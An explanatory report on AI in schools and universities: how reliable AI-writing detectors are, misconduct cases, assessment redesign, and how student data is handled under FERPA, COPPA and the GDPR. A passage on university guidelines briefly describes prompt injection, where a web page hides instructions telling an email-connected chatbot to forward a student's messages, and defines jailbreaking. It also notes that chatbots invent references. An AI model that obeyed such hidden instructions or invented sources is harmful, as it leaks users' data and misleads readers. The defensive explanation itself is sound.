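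All of these methods measure features of the text, not who wrote it. A person who writes plain, regular English may produce text with the same features as a chatbot's. The detector classifies the text by comparing its score with a cut-off, and a stricter cut-off wrongly flags fewer honest students but misses more machine-written work.

The percentages are also easy to misread. Turnitin's figure is an estimate of how much of the text AI produced, so a score of 100% does not mean AI use is certain. Other detectors report a probability, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* warns that treating it as the detector's degree of certainty can also be misleading.

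### How often detectors are wrong

The worst error for an honest student is a false positive, in which a detector flags human-written work as machine-written. Researchers can measure how often this happens by running detectors on texts from before ChatGPT, since people almost certainly wrote them.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays for an American master's program in public policy. On essays from 2020 to 2022, GPTZero wrongly gave its high-confidence "AI" label to 0.1% to 0.3% of essays, depending on the year, and Pangram wrongly gave its "AI" label to 0.0% to 0.1%. These rates rose to as much as 2.8% when the researchers also counted the label "mixed", which is for text judged to be part human and part AI.

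The risk also grows with the number of essays. Each applicant wrote at least five, and Pangram flagged at least one essay from 11.9% of the 2022 applicants when "mixed" labels were counted. Students write far more than five assignments during a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, and its errors are independent, a student who submits 40 has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag.

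The evidence on second-language writers has changed since 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English-language exam. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors misclassified more than half of those essays as AI-generated but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. By contrast, Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

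The two results could both be correct, since the newer study tested different detectors and applicants to a competitive master's program probably write more fluent English than many TOEFL candidates. The newer study is good evidence that a detector can avoid the bias, but a university would still need evidence about its own detector and students.

Park and colleagues tested 13 publicly available AI detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. On documents from 2018 to 2022, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars, a zero-shot detector, flagged almost none of the documents, but all four token-statistics detectors flagged nearly every one, which makes them useless for this kind of writing at their default cut-offs.

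The same researchers compared each manuscript with a version that a professional editor had corrected. Although the author and content were the same, editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, and the test did not include Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram. Still, the results are strong evidence that some detectors respond to style.

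*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on human-written research abstracts that AI had lightly edited, a use of AI that is now common. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. These are not false positives in the strict sense, because AI did change the text. But many courches allow AI to correct grammar, and in those courses a detector could correctly identify AI use and the accusation of misconduct would still be wrong. Second-language writers have the most reason to use this help, so they could face more accusations even if the detector had no bias against their unaided writing.

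Detectors are also less reliable on short passages and on those that mix human and AI sentences. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, concludes that detectors are not yet reliable enough to use as forensic evidence when the stakes are high. Turnitin has reported that its own detector's false positive rate differed significantly between native and non-native writers only on texts below its 300-word minimum. Evidence of bias against autistic writers is so far mostly anecdotal.

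### What a flag is worth

A misconduct panel needs to know how likely it is that a flagged student is innocent. It can't work this out from the false-positive rate alone, because the likelihood also depends on what share of the essays are machine-written.

Suppose students submit 1,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written, and a detector catches 80 of those. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human-written essays, so about 10% of its 89 flags are wrong. With a rate of 5%, it flags 45 human-written essays, and 36% of its 125 flags are wrong.

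The table repeats the calculation for classes with less and more cheating, again with a detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays.

| Machine-written essays per 1,000 | Share of flags that are wrong, 1% false-positive rate | Share of flags that are wrong, 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 75% |
| 100 | 10% | 36% |
| 300 | 3% | 13% |

The same flag is much weaker evidence in a class where almost everyone is honest. It is also weaker when a university scans every submission than when a marker scans only essays they already have good reason to suspect.

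In the main example with the 1% rate, 90% of flagged students are guilty, so a flag alone would meet the "more likely than not" standard of proof. But a panel that found every flagged student guilty would punish nine honest students. With the 5% rate, a flag would still meet that standard, and the panel would punish 45 honest students.

A panel rarely knows the detector's error rates for its own students, or how many of them cheat, so it can't be confident in the 90% figure. An accused student can do little to rebut a percentage but can answer questions about their drafts or their argument, which is a good reason to require such evidence before any finding.

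### Who has dropped detectors and why others keep them

*Catching the wrong students* (2026), an article from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, lists several universities that have stopped using Turnitin's AI detection. The University of California's Los Angeles and San Diego campuses did so in 2024, the University of Waterloo in Canada in September 2025, and Curtin University in Australia in January 2026. Waterloo cited unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations.

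The article adds that British universities have not done the same. That is hard to reconcile with the two mappings of UK policy mentioned earlier, which found that most of the universities they covered had opted out of detectors. Turnitin reports appear in several of the ombudsman's cases, so some British universities have clearly used detectors.

The OIA has not banned detectors, but it asks decision-makers to understand the detectors' limits and weigh a report against the other evidence. It also asks universities to consider whether their assumptions about AI use could be biased against students who are disabled or whose first language is not English. According to IT Brief UK's *Turnitin sees shift from AI detection to classroom use* (2026), Turnitin's own report found that institutions were moving away from relying on detection alone, and that many educators wanted to know how and why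 a student had used AI.

Universities that keep detectors can reasonably argue that markers will suspect some essays with or without software, and that their suspicions may be less accurate. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. GPTZero had labelled as human about a third of the essays that they thought were probably AI-written. This comparison favours the detector because its own labels were treated as correct, but its very low error rate on the older essays is independent evidence that it does better than the officers.

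Dropping the detector could therefore mean that students are judged on untested hunches. Defenders of detectors can also argue that a flag need only start a conversation, and that the prospect of being flagged deters some cheating.

It is hard to keep the flag in that limited role. A marker who has seen a score of 100% may find it hard to listen to the student with an open mind, and at Adelphi the score became the main evidence for a finding. A university that keeps a detector should use one with a demonstrated low false-positive rate on writing like its students', count only high-confidence results, and never base a finding on them alone. If it can't ensure this, it would do better to switch the detector off.

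### Declarations, oral examinations and admissions

Without a detector, a university needs another way to decide a misconduct case. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities in November 2026 and found that the system increasingly relies on declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect.

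HEPI (2026) reports something similar from a separate study of 96 British AI policies. Many require students to declare AI use, keep evidence of how they worked and go through checks, and none explicitly expresses trust in students to use AI responsibly. The full study, *What UK university AI policies actually do* (HEPI, 2026), also used keyword counts to class 86% of the policies as mainly about education and 4% as mainly about detection. But the education keywords included "guidance" and "support", which can appear just as easily in a document about penalties, so the count is better evidence of the policies' tone than of how universities treat accused students.

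Declarations, vivas and admissions all rely on evidence from the student. They avoid the problem of an unexplained percentage but have their own weaknesses. Many students leave declarations blank or incomplete, for reasons including confusion and fear, so a missing declaration proves little by itself.

A viva can show whether a student understands an essay, but this is only indirect evidence of whether they wrote it. A student may forget work they wrote months ago, or may study a chatbot's essay well enough to defend it. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a case in which a university called an international student to a viva after a Turnitin report, without first sharing its evidence. The university then gave the coursework a zero because the student hadn't shown a good understanding of it. The student said that too much time had passed, and that they had used Grammarly because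 they believed second-language writers were allowed to.

The ombudsman upheld the complaint. The viva tested the student's knowledge of the subject but gave them no chance to explain how they had done the assignment, and the university relied on its outcome alone. The appeal decision also did not deal properly with the point about Grammarly. This is another example of the editing problem, and the university could have avoided much of the dispute by stating in advance whether such tools were allowed.

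An admission is stronger evidence, if the student really made it. In another OIA case, a university said that an international student had admitted in a viva to translating and paraphrasing with AI. The transcript showed only that the student had used Google to find synonyms. The ombudsman partly upheld the complaint, though it accepted a separate finding that someone else had given the student too much help. Keeping a recording or full transcript as a safeguard takes little effort, and the transcript was decisive in this case.

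The ombudsman, the OIA, upholds findings when the procedure is sound. One student told examiners in a viva that AI had helped to write their dissertation, which they had not acknowledged on the declaration form. The OIA let the mark of zero stand because the university had also considered draft notes and written responses, and had pointed the student to its rules in an earlier misconduct case. The student was disappointed to receive no credit for honesty. A university that wants honest answers in vivas might consider a lighter penalty for students who give them, although this would also pressure innocent students to confess.

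These cases come from a set of six that the ombudsman published on 15 July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. The ombudsman upheld two complaints, partly upheld one, rejected two and settled one. In one rejected complaint, the OIA's sixth case, the student had run the marker's feedback through a detector. The six cases can't show how often procedures fail, because the ombudsman says it receives few complaints about AI, and it publishes the summaries to teach universities.

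Fairbairn and Sokol (2026) surveyed experienced lawyers for *UK universities’ academic misconduct procedures are not fair* and found them consistently sceptical that the procedures were consistent and robust. Lawyers mostly see disputed cases, which probably makes them more pessimistic than the average case would justify. But Oldham writes in *Rigour and warmth are not a trade-off* that misconduct referrals are rising, and a panel with more cases has less time to read drafts and write out its reasons.

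The Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, and Advance HE, a charity that works to improve university teaching, have published a report with research and guidance on AI. Wonkhe's *OfS has handed SUs a rulebook for challenging how universities handle AI* (2026) picks out paragraphs that students' unions can cite to their universities, though it also finds shortcomings in the report.

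### A thesis cites sources that do not exist

Chatbots sometimes invent references, and these are the closest thing to checkable evidence of AI misuse, because anyone can look for the cited article or court ruling. But an invented reference doesn't show how much of a thesis a chatbot wrote, and a reference that looks invented may be a real one cited incorrectly.

Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports on three rulings from the summer of 2026 by the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for education cases. The court requires solid evidence of AI fraud. In one case, a marketing student at the University of Groningen had submitted a thesis with AI-generated errors in the reference list. The student said they had asked ChatGPT to reorganise the list, and provided an earlier version without the errors.

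The university's examination board still found fraud, partly because three references in the main text were missing from the bibliography and the board concluded that these were invented too. The judge searched for them online and quickly found a matching source for each. The court cleared this student but not the students in the other two cases. Both the earlier version of the bibliography and the judge's search were important in this case.

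The OIA, the ombudsman for England and Wales, had handled a similar dispute. A university treated false references in a postgraduate student's work as a strong sign of AI use. The student said they had recorded the sources wrongly, and supplied the correct ones along with earlier drafts. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it rejected this evidence, and the university agreed to reconsider the case.

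A student in Dubai had less success. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that on 29 October 2026 the emirate's Court of Cassation upheld the student's dismissal from a law program. The student had argued that AI detectors are unreliable, but the court answered that such doubts did not invalidate the other evidence. An expert had found that the thesis cited court rulings that did not exist or were presented incorrectly.

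The Dubai ruling suggests a simpler approach for universities. If their rules make submitting fabricated sources an offence, they can prove it by checking the references, without proving that a chatbot supplied them. The penalty should still depend on whether the student was careless or dishonest, since a badly formatted bibliography and a made-up judgment in a law thesis are very different failings.

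### Supervised and open assessment

Redesigning an assessment can make it unnecessary to find out afterwards how a student produced the work. British universities seem to be making a decided move away from detecting misconduct and towards redesigning assessments and teaching students about AI, according to *Keeping the learning real in the AI age requires coordination* (Abrahams and McVitty, 2026). The paper draws on a policy review and three discussions with university leaders and student representatives. Three discussions are a small sample, and Abrahams works for Studiosity, which sells study support to universities, but the ombudsman's guidance and Turnitin's own report are consistent with the paper's account.

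The University of Sydney's two-lane model is the best-known version. It divides assessments into two kinds:

- Secure assessments certify what a student can do. They take place under supervision, for example in an exam room, a laboratory or an oral examination, and the teacher decides whether students may use AI.
- Open assessments help students to learn. They are unsupervised, students may use AI, and teachers show them how to use it well.

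The two-lane model has no category for unsupervised work in which AI is banned. Such a ban is hard to enforce and gives an advantage to students who ignore it. The levels of the AI Assessment Scale have the same weakness when students work at home, because a rule that allows planning with a chatbot but not drafting relies on their honesty. Under the two-lane model, a teacher can still advise students to write a first draft alone, but doesn't treat the draft as proof that they did.

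Australia's regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), takes a similar view. Its 2025 guidance, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, accepts that universities cannot reliably detect AI use in unsupervised work and urges them to change how they assess students. Universities can put secure assessments at selected points across a degree, include one in every unit, or combine the two. The guidance does not require Sydney's model, but universities remain responsible for ensuring that graduates have learned what their degrees certify.

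Securing assessment only at selected points across a degree takes fewer resources than securing it in every unit, and it avoids filling every course with exams. But departments must agree on what a graduate must be able to do and where to test it, which is difficult when students choose most of their own courses. A secure assessment in every unit is easier to organise but leaves less room for long projects.

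### Cost, access and what an exam can measure

Supervision takes staff time. Suppose a course of 300 students replaces its final essay with a 20-minute oral examination. One examiner would need 100 hours for the examinations alone. Using two examiners would be fairer but would take 200 staff hours. Scheduling and resits would add more. However, the university would no longer have to mark the essays and would have fewer misconduct cases to investigate. For a seminar of 15, the same change would take one examiner five hours, so it is much easier to recommend.

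Schools can supervise written work more easily than universities can, because pupils already spend most of the school week in a room with a teacher. A history teacher who wants to know whether pupils can write an argument can have them write one in class, though this takes up teaching time.

Supervised work can also exclude students. Abrahams and McVitty warn that it creates problems of inclusion, is hard to deliver at scale and is itself becoming more vulnerable. Timed exams are harder for students who read slowly because of dyslexia or are writing in a second language, and oral exams can be very hard for students with a stammer or severe anxiety. The autistic student in the ombudsman's case could not attend a disciplinary panel because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement, and might have struggled just as much with an oral exam.

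Universities can offer extra time, a choice of format or a quiet room, and should plan for these when they design the assessment. Some students prefer the newer formats. Otley (2026), a student union officer in Manchester, enjoyed an oral assessment on a familiar topic but cautions in *Students just need to know where they stand on AI* that introducing a new format without explaining it only moves the anxiety elsewhere.

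Validity, or whether an assessment measures what it is meant to, is a harder problem than cost. Supervision reliably shows who did the work, but a three-hour exam can't test whether someone can plan a research project, spend weeks in an archive and revise a weak argument. If a degree is supposed to certify those abilities, replacing every essay with an exam would make the results more secure but less meaningful. Open work can test those abilities, but the mark then reflects what the student can do with a chatbot, which is sensible to measure in some courses and misleading in others.

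The weighting of marks matters too. If open assignments make up 70% of the grade and students can fail the supervised exam but still pass the course, the exam certifies very little. To make it certify more, a university has to require students to pass it. This puts more pressure on a single exam, so there is good reason to allow resits.

Differences between courses can also be unfair when the courses count towards the same qualification. *The perfect storm*, a report on AI and assessment, warns that treating students on the same award inconsistently puts academic standards at risk. If a department moves half its courses to supervised exams and leaves the rest on take-home essays, it may award the same degree on quite different evidence, depending on which options a student chose.

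The dissertation is the hardest assessment to fit into two lanes, because nobody can watch a student work for six months. The alternatives that HEPI recommends, such as staged submissions and oral defences, suit it fairly well. A supervisor who has discussed three drafts with a student knows a good deal about whose argument it is, and a viva soon after submission can test what the drafts leave unclear. The university should announce the viva at the start and hold it for every student as part of the assessment, so that it doesn't have to decide whom to suspect and honest students don't have to take the invitation as an accusation.

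## What student data the rules protect

The data rules in chatbot policies limit what students and staff may type and which accounts they may use. The account determines what the vendor may do with the text. Teachers sometimes enter facts about their pupils. People also tell chatbots about their health, money and families, so a student who hands over a chat log to answer a misconduct charge may reveal far more than how they wrote the essay.

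### What happens to a prompt

A chatbot prompt goes to the vendor's servers, where the model processes it. The vendor also receives other data. For personal accounts, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists uploaded files, device and browser details, the user's general location, and information from any connected apps.

Encryption protects a prompt from outsiders while it is being sent, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promises it to institutional customers. It doesn't hide the prompt from the vendor, whose software must read the text to answer. Google offers institutions a stronger form that prevents its own systems, including Gemini, from reading chosen files.

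The vendor then stores the conversation. OpenAI stores content from consumer accounts on its own and its contractors' systems in the United States and around the world. Eligible customers of ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, can choose a storage region such as Europe, the UK or Australia, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

People may read some of what the vendor stores. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors see consumer content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user opts out, improve its models. Google has human reviewers read a subset of consumer Gemini chats. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but the text could still include a pupil's name that a teacher typed. Google asks users not to enter confidential information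 that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

For institutional accounts, Google promises no human review without permission. That promise appears in a sentence about model training, so it may not cover a security investigation.

OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns that the administrator of an institutional account may be able to see, export and keep a user's prompts, files and chat history. A student who asks the university's chatbot about depression, or about challenging a grade, therefore has less protection from the university than on a personal account, though more from the vendor. Universities should explain this before students first log in.

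The vendor may also use the conversation to train later models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to predict text better. The model doesn't store the essay as a document, but models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them. The chance of any one essay resurfacing is probably small, though neither the student nor the school can check.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new conversations. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. OpenAI does not train on ChatGPT Edu conversations by default, but the institution's administrator can choose to share them.

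Google's terms are similar. Google trains on consumer Gemini chats while the Keep Activity setting is on, and on institutional content only with permission. It also promises institutions that it won't use feedback to train the models behind their service.

Retention periods differ more, as does who controls them:

| Account | How long the vendor keeps a chat by default | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|
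| Consumer ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it | The user |
| ChatGPT Edu | As long as the institution chooses | The administrator |
| Consumer Gemini | 18 months | The user, to 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Gemini app on an institutional account | 18 months | The administrator, to 3 or 36 months |

Chatbot companies can keep a chat after the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company removes a deleted chat from view immediately and schedules permanent deletion within 30 days, except for chats it has already separated from the account or must keep for security or legal reasons. Files the user saved separately remain until the user deletes them too. Google keeps human-reviewed chats from consumer Gemini accounts for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

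A court can also override a vendor's deletion promise. In 2025 the court in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to retain consumer chats, including deleted ones. The order did not affect ChatGPT Edu, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI was no longer required to retain new chats after 26 September 2025, but in October it was still storing some chats created between April and September.

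All the institutional protections depend on using the managed account. OpenAI lets people stay signed in to a personal and a managed account and switch between them. If a student pastes interview transcripts into the personal account by mistake, the consumer terms apply, whatever contract the university has signed.

### When data counts as personal

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The definition is broad enough to include schoolwork, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data.

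An education record is a narrower category under FERPA, the US student-records law. It is a record that directly relates to a student and that a school, or someone acting for the school, maintains. An essay in the school's files is normally an education record, but a draft on the student's own laptop is not, even if it contains the same personal details.

Data is anonymised when nobody can reasonably link it to a person. Replacing names with codes isn't enough if someone keeps the key. Under the GDPR, such data is pseudonymised and still counts as personal data.

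Suppose a pupil writes about leaving Kharkiv at 12, learning the oboe and losing a brother in a road accident. The teacher deletes the pupil's name and pastes the essay into a chatbot. Anyone at the school would recognise the writer, and a stranger could probably find the accident in the local news. The teacher would have to remove most of the story to make the essay anonymous, which would leave little to give feedback on.

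Writing style can also reveal personal information. Ng, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI* that generative AI could infer someone's gender, race or health from their language without seeing any records. These guesses may be wrong and don't include a name, but they can narrow down who wrote a text or reveal something the writer chose to leave out.

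### FERPA, COPPA and New York's Law 2-d

FERPA applies to American schools and universities that receive federal education funding. It gives parents the right to see their child's education records, and it generally requires written consent before a school discloses identifiable information from those records. These rights pass to the student when the student turns 18 or enters higher education.

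The school-official exception lets a school share records without consent with officials who have a legitimate educational interest in them. A company can count as a school official if it meets three conditions:

- It performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.
- The school directly controls how the company uses and maintains the records.
- The company uses the records only for the purpose for which the school shared them, and does not pass them on without authority.

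A consumer chatbot account is unlikely to qualify, because the vendor sets the terms and may use the text to improve its products. An institutional contract can qualify if it gives the school enough control. FERPA does not require a written contract for this, but without one a school would struggle to show that it had direct control.

FERPA restricts schools, so a student who pastes their own essay into ChatGPT does not violate it, however personal the essay is. Ng and colleagues warn that universities relying on FERPA may leave vendors some freedom to use student metadata, which is data about students' activity rather than its content. They contrast this with stricter Canadian rules on sharing data with outside organisations.

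The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) binds companies rather than schools. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) implements the act. It covers online services directed to children under 13, and other services whose operators actually know they are collecting a child's personal information. Before collecting a child's information, the company must notify parents and get verifiable consent. Parents can review and delete what the company holds, and the company may not demand more information than an activity reasonably needs. The vendor of a general-purpose chatbot may not know that a user is 11, but a vendor with a contract to serve a primary school would find it hard to claim it didn't know its users were under 13.

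The commission amended the rule in 2025. The rule's definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers, which could matter for chatbots that pupils speak to. The amendments also change companies' duties on data security, retention and deletion. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Dupree and Bates (2026) note in *COPPA’s Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect* that companies that missed the deadline now risk enforcement.

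The amended rule does not settle whether a school can consent for parents. The Federal Trade Commission proposed adding this power to the rule but dropped the idea because the Department of Education was planning changes to FERPA that might conflict with it. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the commission's older guidance still permits schools to authorise data collection for educational technology. A district that wants a chatbot for ten-year-olds can therefore consent on parents' behalf, but it would be relying only on guidance, which the commission can change more easily than a rule.

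New York State's Education Law 2-d is more specific about vendors than FERPA is. According to New York City Public Schools, the law and its regulations require each vendor to sign an agreement on how it will handle student information, explain what it collects and how it protects it, and meet recognised security standards. A teacher who opens a free account on their own has no such agreement, and changing the privacy settings doesn't create one, so the teacher should not use the account for student information.

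### Who is responsible under the GDPR

The GDPR and the UK's own version of it divide responsibility between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

When a school provides Gemini under contract, the school is normally the controller and Google the processor, because Google agrees to process customer data only on the customer's instructions. On a consumer account, Google decides for itself how to use the data, so it is a controller. It gives its own legal grounds for using the chats, including a legitimate interest in improving its products. A teacher who enters pupils' details into a consumer account is therefore giving them to Google to use for its own purposes.

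A controller needs a lawful basis for each use of personal data. Consent is one of six, but it often suits schools poorly because a pupil who can't easily refuse a teacher isn't consenting freely. State schools more often rely on their public task of providing education. Information about health or disability needs an additional justification.

If a planned use is likely to create a high risk for people, the controller must first carry out a data protection impact assessment. The assessment covers what will happen to the data, whether this is necessary and proportionate, and how to reduce the risks. Google publishes a guide to help schools and other public bodies assess Gemini, but each school still has to decide whether it needs to put pupils' data into a chatbot at all.

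### What 43 universities tell their users

A privacy law does little to help students who don't know how it applies to the text they paste into a chatbot. To study how universities explain the risks, Ng and colleagues collected guidelines from 43 universities in 12 countries, mostly from the top 100 of a world ranking, between June and December 2024. They developed a list of codes from 18 universities' guidelines and applied it to the others. Two coders working separately on 22 sets of guidelines reached a kappa of 0.65, where 0 means no better agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They also examined separate guidance from the IT departments of 19 of the universities.

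The guidelines cover privacy much more often than security. Thirty of the universities discuss personal or sensitive information. Only eight mention malicious use, and four discuss vulnerabilities and exploits such as "jailbreaking" (wording prompts so that a chatbot ignores its safety rules).

Few guidelines prepare users for attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that the chatbot will read. For example, a student might ask a chatbot with access to their email to summarise a web page that contains invisible instructions to forward their messages. The usual advice not to enter confidential data does not prevent this, because the chatbot can already reach the data. Google checks for such threats before Gemini acts on a request, but users still need to know why connecting a chatbot to their email is risky.

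Advice on what to protect is often vague. Some guidelines use "proprietary", "confidential" and "restricted" without explaining how they differ. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore forbids uploading confidential, sensitive or personal data but leaves the details to a national law and a separate university policy. The California Institute of Technology's guidance is more helpful because it gives examples, including unpublished research and personnel data.

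Berkeley sorts data into numbered protection levels and states which levels particular tools may receive. Anyone may put its lowest level, public information, into any generative AI tool. Users still have to know their data's level, but they have a definite rule to consult. The guidelines are also hard to read. North American ones averaged 27 on the Flesch reading-ease scale and European ones averaged 38, where lower scores mean harder text.

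Ng and colleagues describe holding individuals accountable as a predominant approach across the universities, but they don't count how many universities do this. The University of California, Los Angeles, makes users responsible for learning about the tools' limitations and risks. McGill tells students to remove identifying details from their prompts. Berkeley warns that people who accept a vendor's online terms without authority to sign for the university may face personal consequences.

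Some of this is unavoidable, since a university can't check every prompt a student types at home. But it is unreasonable to leave students to compare dozens of products when they can't inspect a vendor's servers or negotiate its contract. A licensed tool removes much of that burden. Ng and colleagues caution that universities may then simply trust the vendor, and that these licences mainly address the threat of student data being used for training. IT departments often add little, as 16 of the 19 only refer users to existing data protection policies.

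The sample consists of prominent, research-intensive universities with guidelines in English. Poorer institutions may well do worse, since they have less money for licences and specialist staff. The documents date from 2024, and some universities have probably improved theirs since then.

### Breaches at school vendors

AllHere Education, which built a chatbot called Ed for the Los Angeles school district, is the best-known school chatbot company to fail. Ng and colleagues note that its collapse raised questions about what would happen to the sensitive student data the company had collected. The case shows why a contract should state what happens to the data if the vendor fails.

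Two large breaches in 2026 involved other kinds of school vendor. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Over 3 Million People Hit by Frontline Education Data Breach* that one at Frontline Education in August affected more than 3 million school district staff and students. Earlier filings with state authorities had suggested 1.3 million. Blume, Khouri and Kaleem (2026) report in *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* that hackers took the data of millions of current and former California pupils from Educational Testing Service, which helps run the state's standardised tests.

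Both breaches show that a vendor working under an official arrangement with schools can still lose their data, though neither is evidence about the security of chatbots. A chatbot vendor may hold more revealing material than test scores, because pupils can type anything into a chat. A short retention period leaves less to steal, whereas a ban on using student data to train models would not have limited either theft. An administrator who doesn't need 18 months of pupils' Gemini chats should therefore choose the three-month setting.

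### A teacher simplifies a special education plan

In the United States, a special education plan, called an individualized education program, describes a child's disability, current performance and goals, and the services the school must provide. A teacher might paste one into a chatbot and ask for a one-page version in plain English for the child's art teacher. Britten's work with districts, described earlier, suggests that staff sometimes enter documents like this.

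A teacher may not enter the plan into a chatbot on a consumer account. The plan is an education record, and the school has no direct control over what the vendor does with it, so the school-official exception is unlikely to apply. The teacher would be disclosing the record without the parents' consent. Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) similarly forbids its community from entering student records into a tool unless the university has approved the tool for that level of data.

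The disclosure happens as soon as the vendor receives the text, so switching off training doesn't prevent it. COPPA doesn't help the family because it covers information that companies collect online from children, and here the teacher supplied it. A teacher who has already pasted the plan should delete the chat and any separately saved file, then tell the school so that it can decide whether to inform the family. Using a personal account doesn't necessarily keep the exchange private. VCU warns that chats about university business may be open to public-records requests even on personal accounts.

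The teacher may go ahead with an approved tool if the approval covers special education records. A district might approve a chatbot for planning lessons without approving it for information about a child's disability. The art teacher should also receive only the parts of the plan they need for their work.

The teacher then has to check the summary against the original. If the plan requires both spoken and written instructions, a summary that says "give clear instructions" leaves out how they must be given. New York City requires qualified professionals to develop all special education documents, so a chatbot there could not write the plan. A checked summary seems acceptable as long as nobody uses it in place of the plan.

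Removing the child's name would rarely make a consumer account acceptable, because the plan may still contain the school, a date of birth, a diagnosis and years of test results. FERPA treats information as identifiable if a reasonable person in the school community, without personal knowledge of the circumstances, could use it to identify the student with reasonable certainty. If only one fourth-grader at the school uses a wheelchair and a speech device, those two facts are enough to identify the child.

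A teacher could keep deleting details until the plan passed this test, but it is hard to know when enough are gone. It is easier to ask the consumer chatbot for something that involves no child, such as an explanation of "preferential seating" or a blank one-page template to fill in by hand. Removing the name, even with an approved tool, is worth the few seconds it takes because it reduces the harm if someone steals the vendor's data.

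### Māori data at the University of Otago

The privacy laws above protect information about individuals. The University of Otago (2026) in New Zealand also restricts the use of information that concerns a whole people. Its policy on AI systems, in force since 20 May 2026, defines Māori data as knowledge that comes from Māori or concerns them, including their language, culture and environments, and that is digital or could be digitised. Māori data sovereignty refers to the rights and interests that Māori have in how others collect, own and apply this data.

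A recording of a traditional song or a survey of a tribe's fishing grounds could be Māori data even if it identifies no living person. FERPA and the GDPR would generally not protect it in that case. At Otago, staff need written endorsement from the Chief Digital Officer before using Māori data with AI, unless research ethics approval or appropriate consent already covers the use. The same rule applies to Pacific data, which the policy does not define.

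A collective rule makes sense because one person's consent may not be enough. A singer can agree to the use of their own voice, but others in the community may also have an interest in the song. If a vendor trains on the recording, the community can't easily withdraw it, and a model may later imitate the song badly or out of context. The policy warns that AI output can misidentify or exclude Māori and Pacific perspectives.

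The rule can conflict with another part of the policy, which permits staff to process public information in any AI system. A published Māori dictionary, for example, is both public information and Māori data. The rule on Māori data presumably prevails because it is more specific, but then a lecturer might need written endorsement to have a chatbot translate a Māori greeting. The policy also does not specify who can give "appropriate consent" for a group.

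The university's Chief Digital Officer decides whether to endorse a use of Māori data. The policy refers staff to Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network, for guidance on the definitions, and expects them to consult cultural advisers where appropriate when they check AI output. But it doesn't explicitly require the officer to consult Māori before approving the use of their data, which seems a significant omission in a rule meant to protect Māori authority over that data.

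## How chatbots are approved, bought and switched off

A rule that students may use only approved tools has little effect until someone approves one. Approval is up to the staff who read vendors' contracts, negotiate prices and manage school laptops. They also enforce bans, often by switching off chatbots that vendors added to products the school had bought years earlier.

### New York City's review

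New York City's school system reviews software through its Enterprise Request Management Application (ERMA). According to News12 New York, AI tools go through this ten-step process before any city school can use them with student data. The school system's page for families explains what the review checks but doesn't list ten steps.

A teacher who wants to use a chatbot first looks it up on the city's Ed Tech Portal, which lists approved tools. If the tool isn't there, staff should work with the vendor to request a review, according to *September 2025* (2025), a bulletin for the city's school staff. Principals and designated contacts can enter the request, so most teachers need a colleague's help to start the review.

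The vendor must then provide the signed agreement and the explanation of its data practices that state law requires. New York City's Department of Education (NYC DOE) has published many of these explanations. In one, a digital yearbook company described its product and the personal data it needed, and ticked a box agreeing to encrypt that data in transit and in storage.

The NYC DOE disclosures also include a term that lets a vendor share personal data with a subcontractor only under a written agreement with protections at least as strong as the vendor's own. This matters for chatbots because many education companies build their products on a model from a larger firm such as OpenAI or Google, so a pupil using a maths tutor may be sending their words to two companies without realising it.

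New York City Public Schools uses ERMA to confirm that each vendor has met the state's requirements, but much of the evidence comes from the vendor. When a vendor ticks a box to say it meets a requirement, the city gets a promise it can enforce but no proof that the vendor has kept it.

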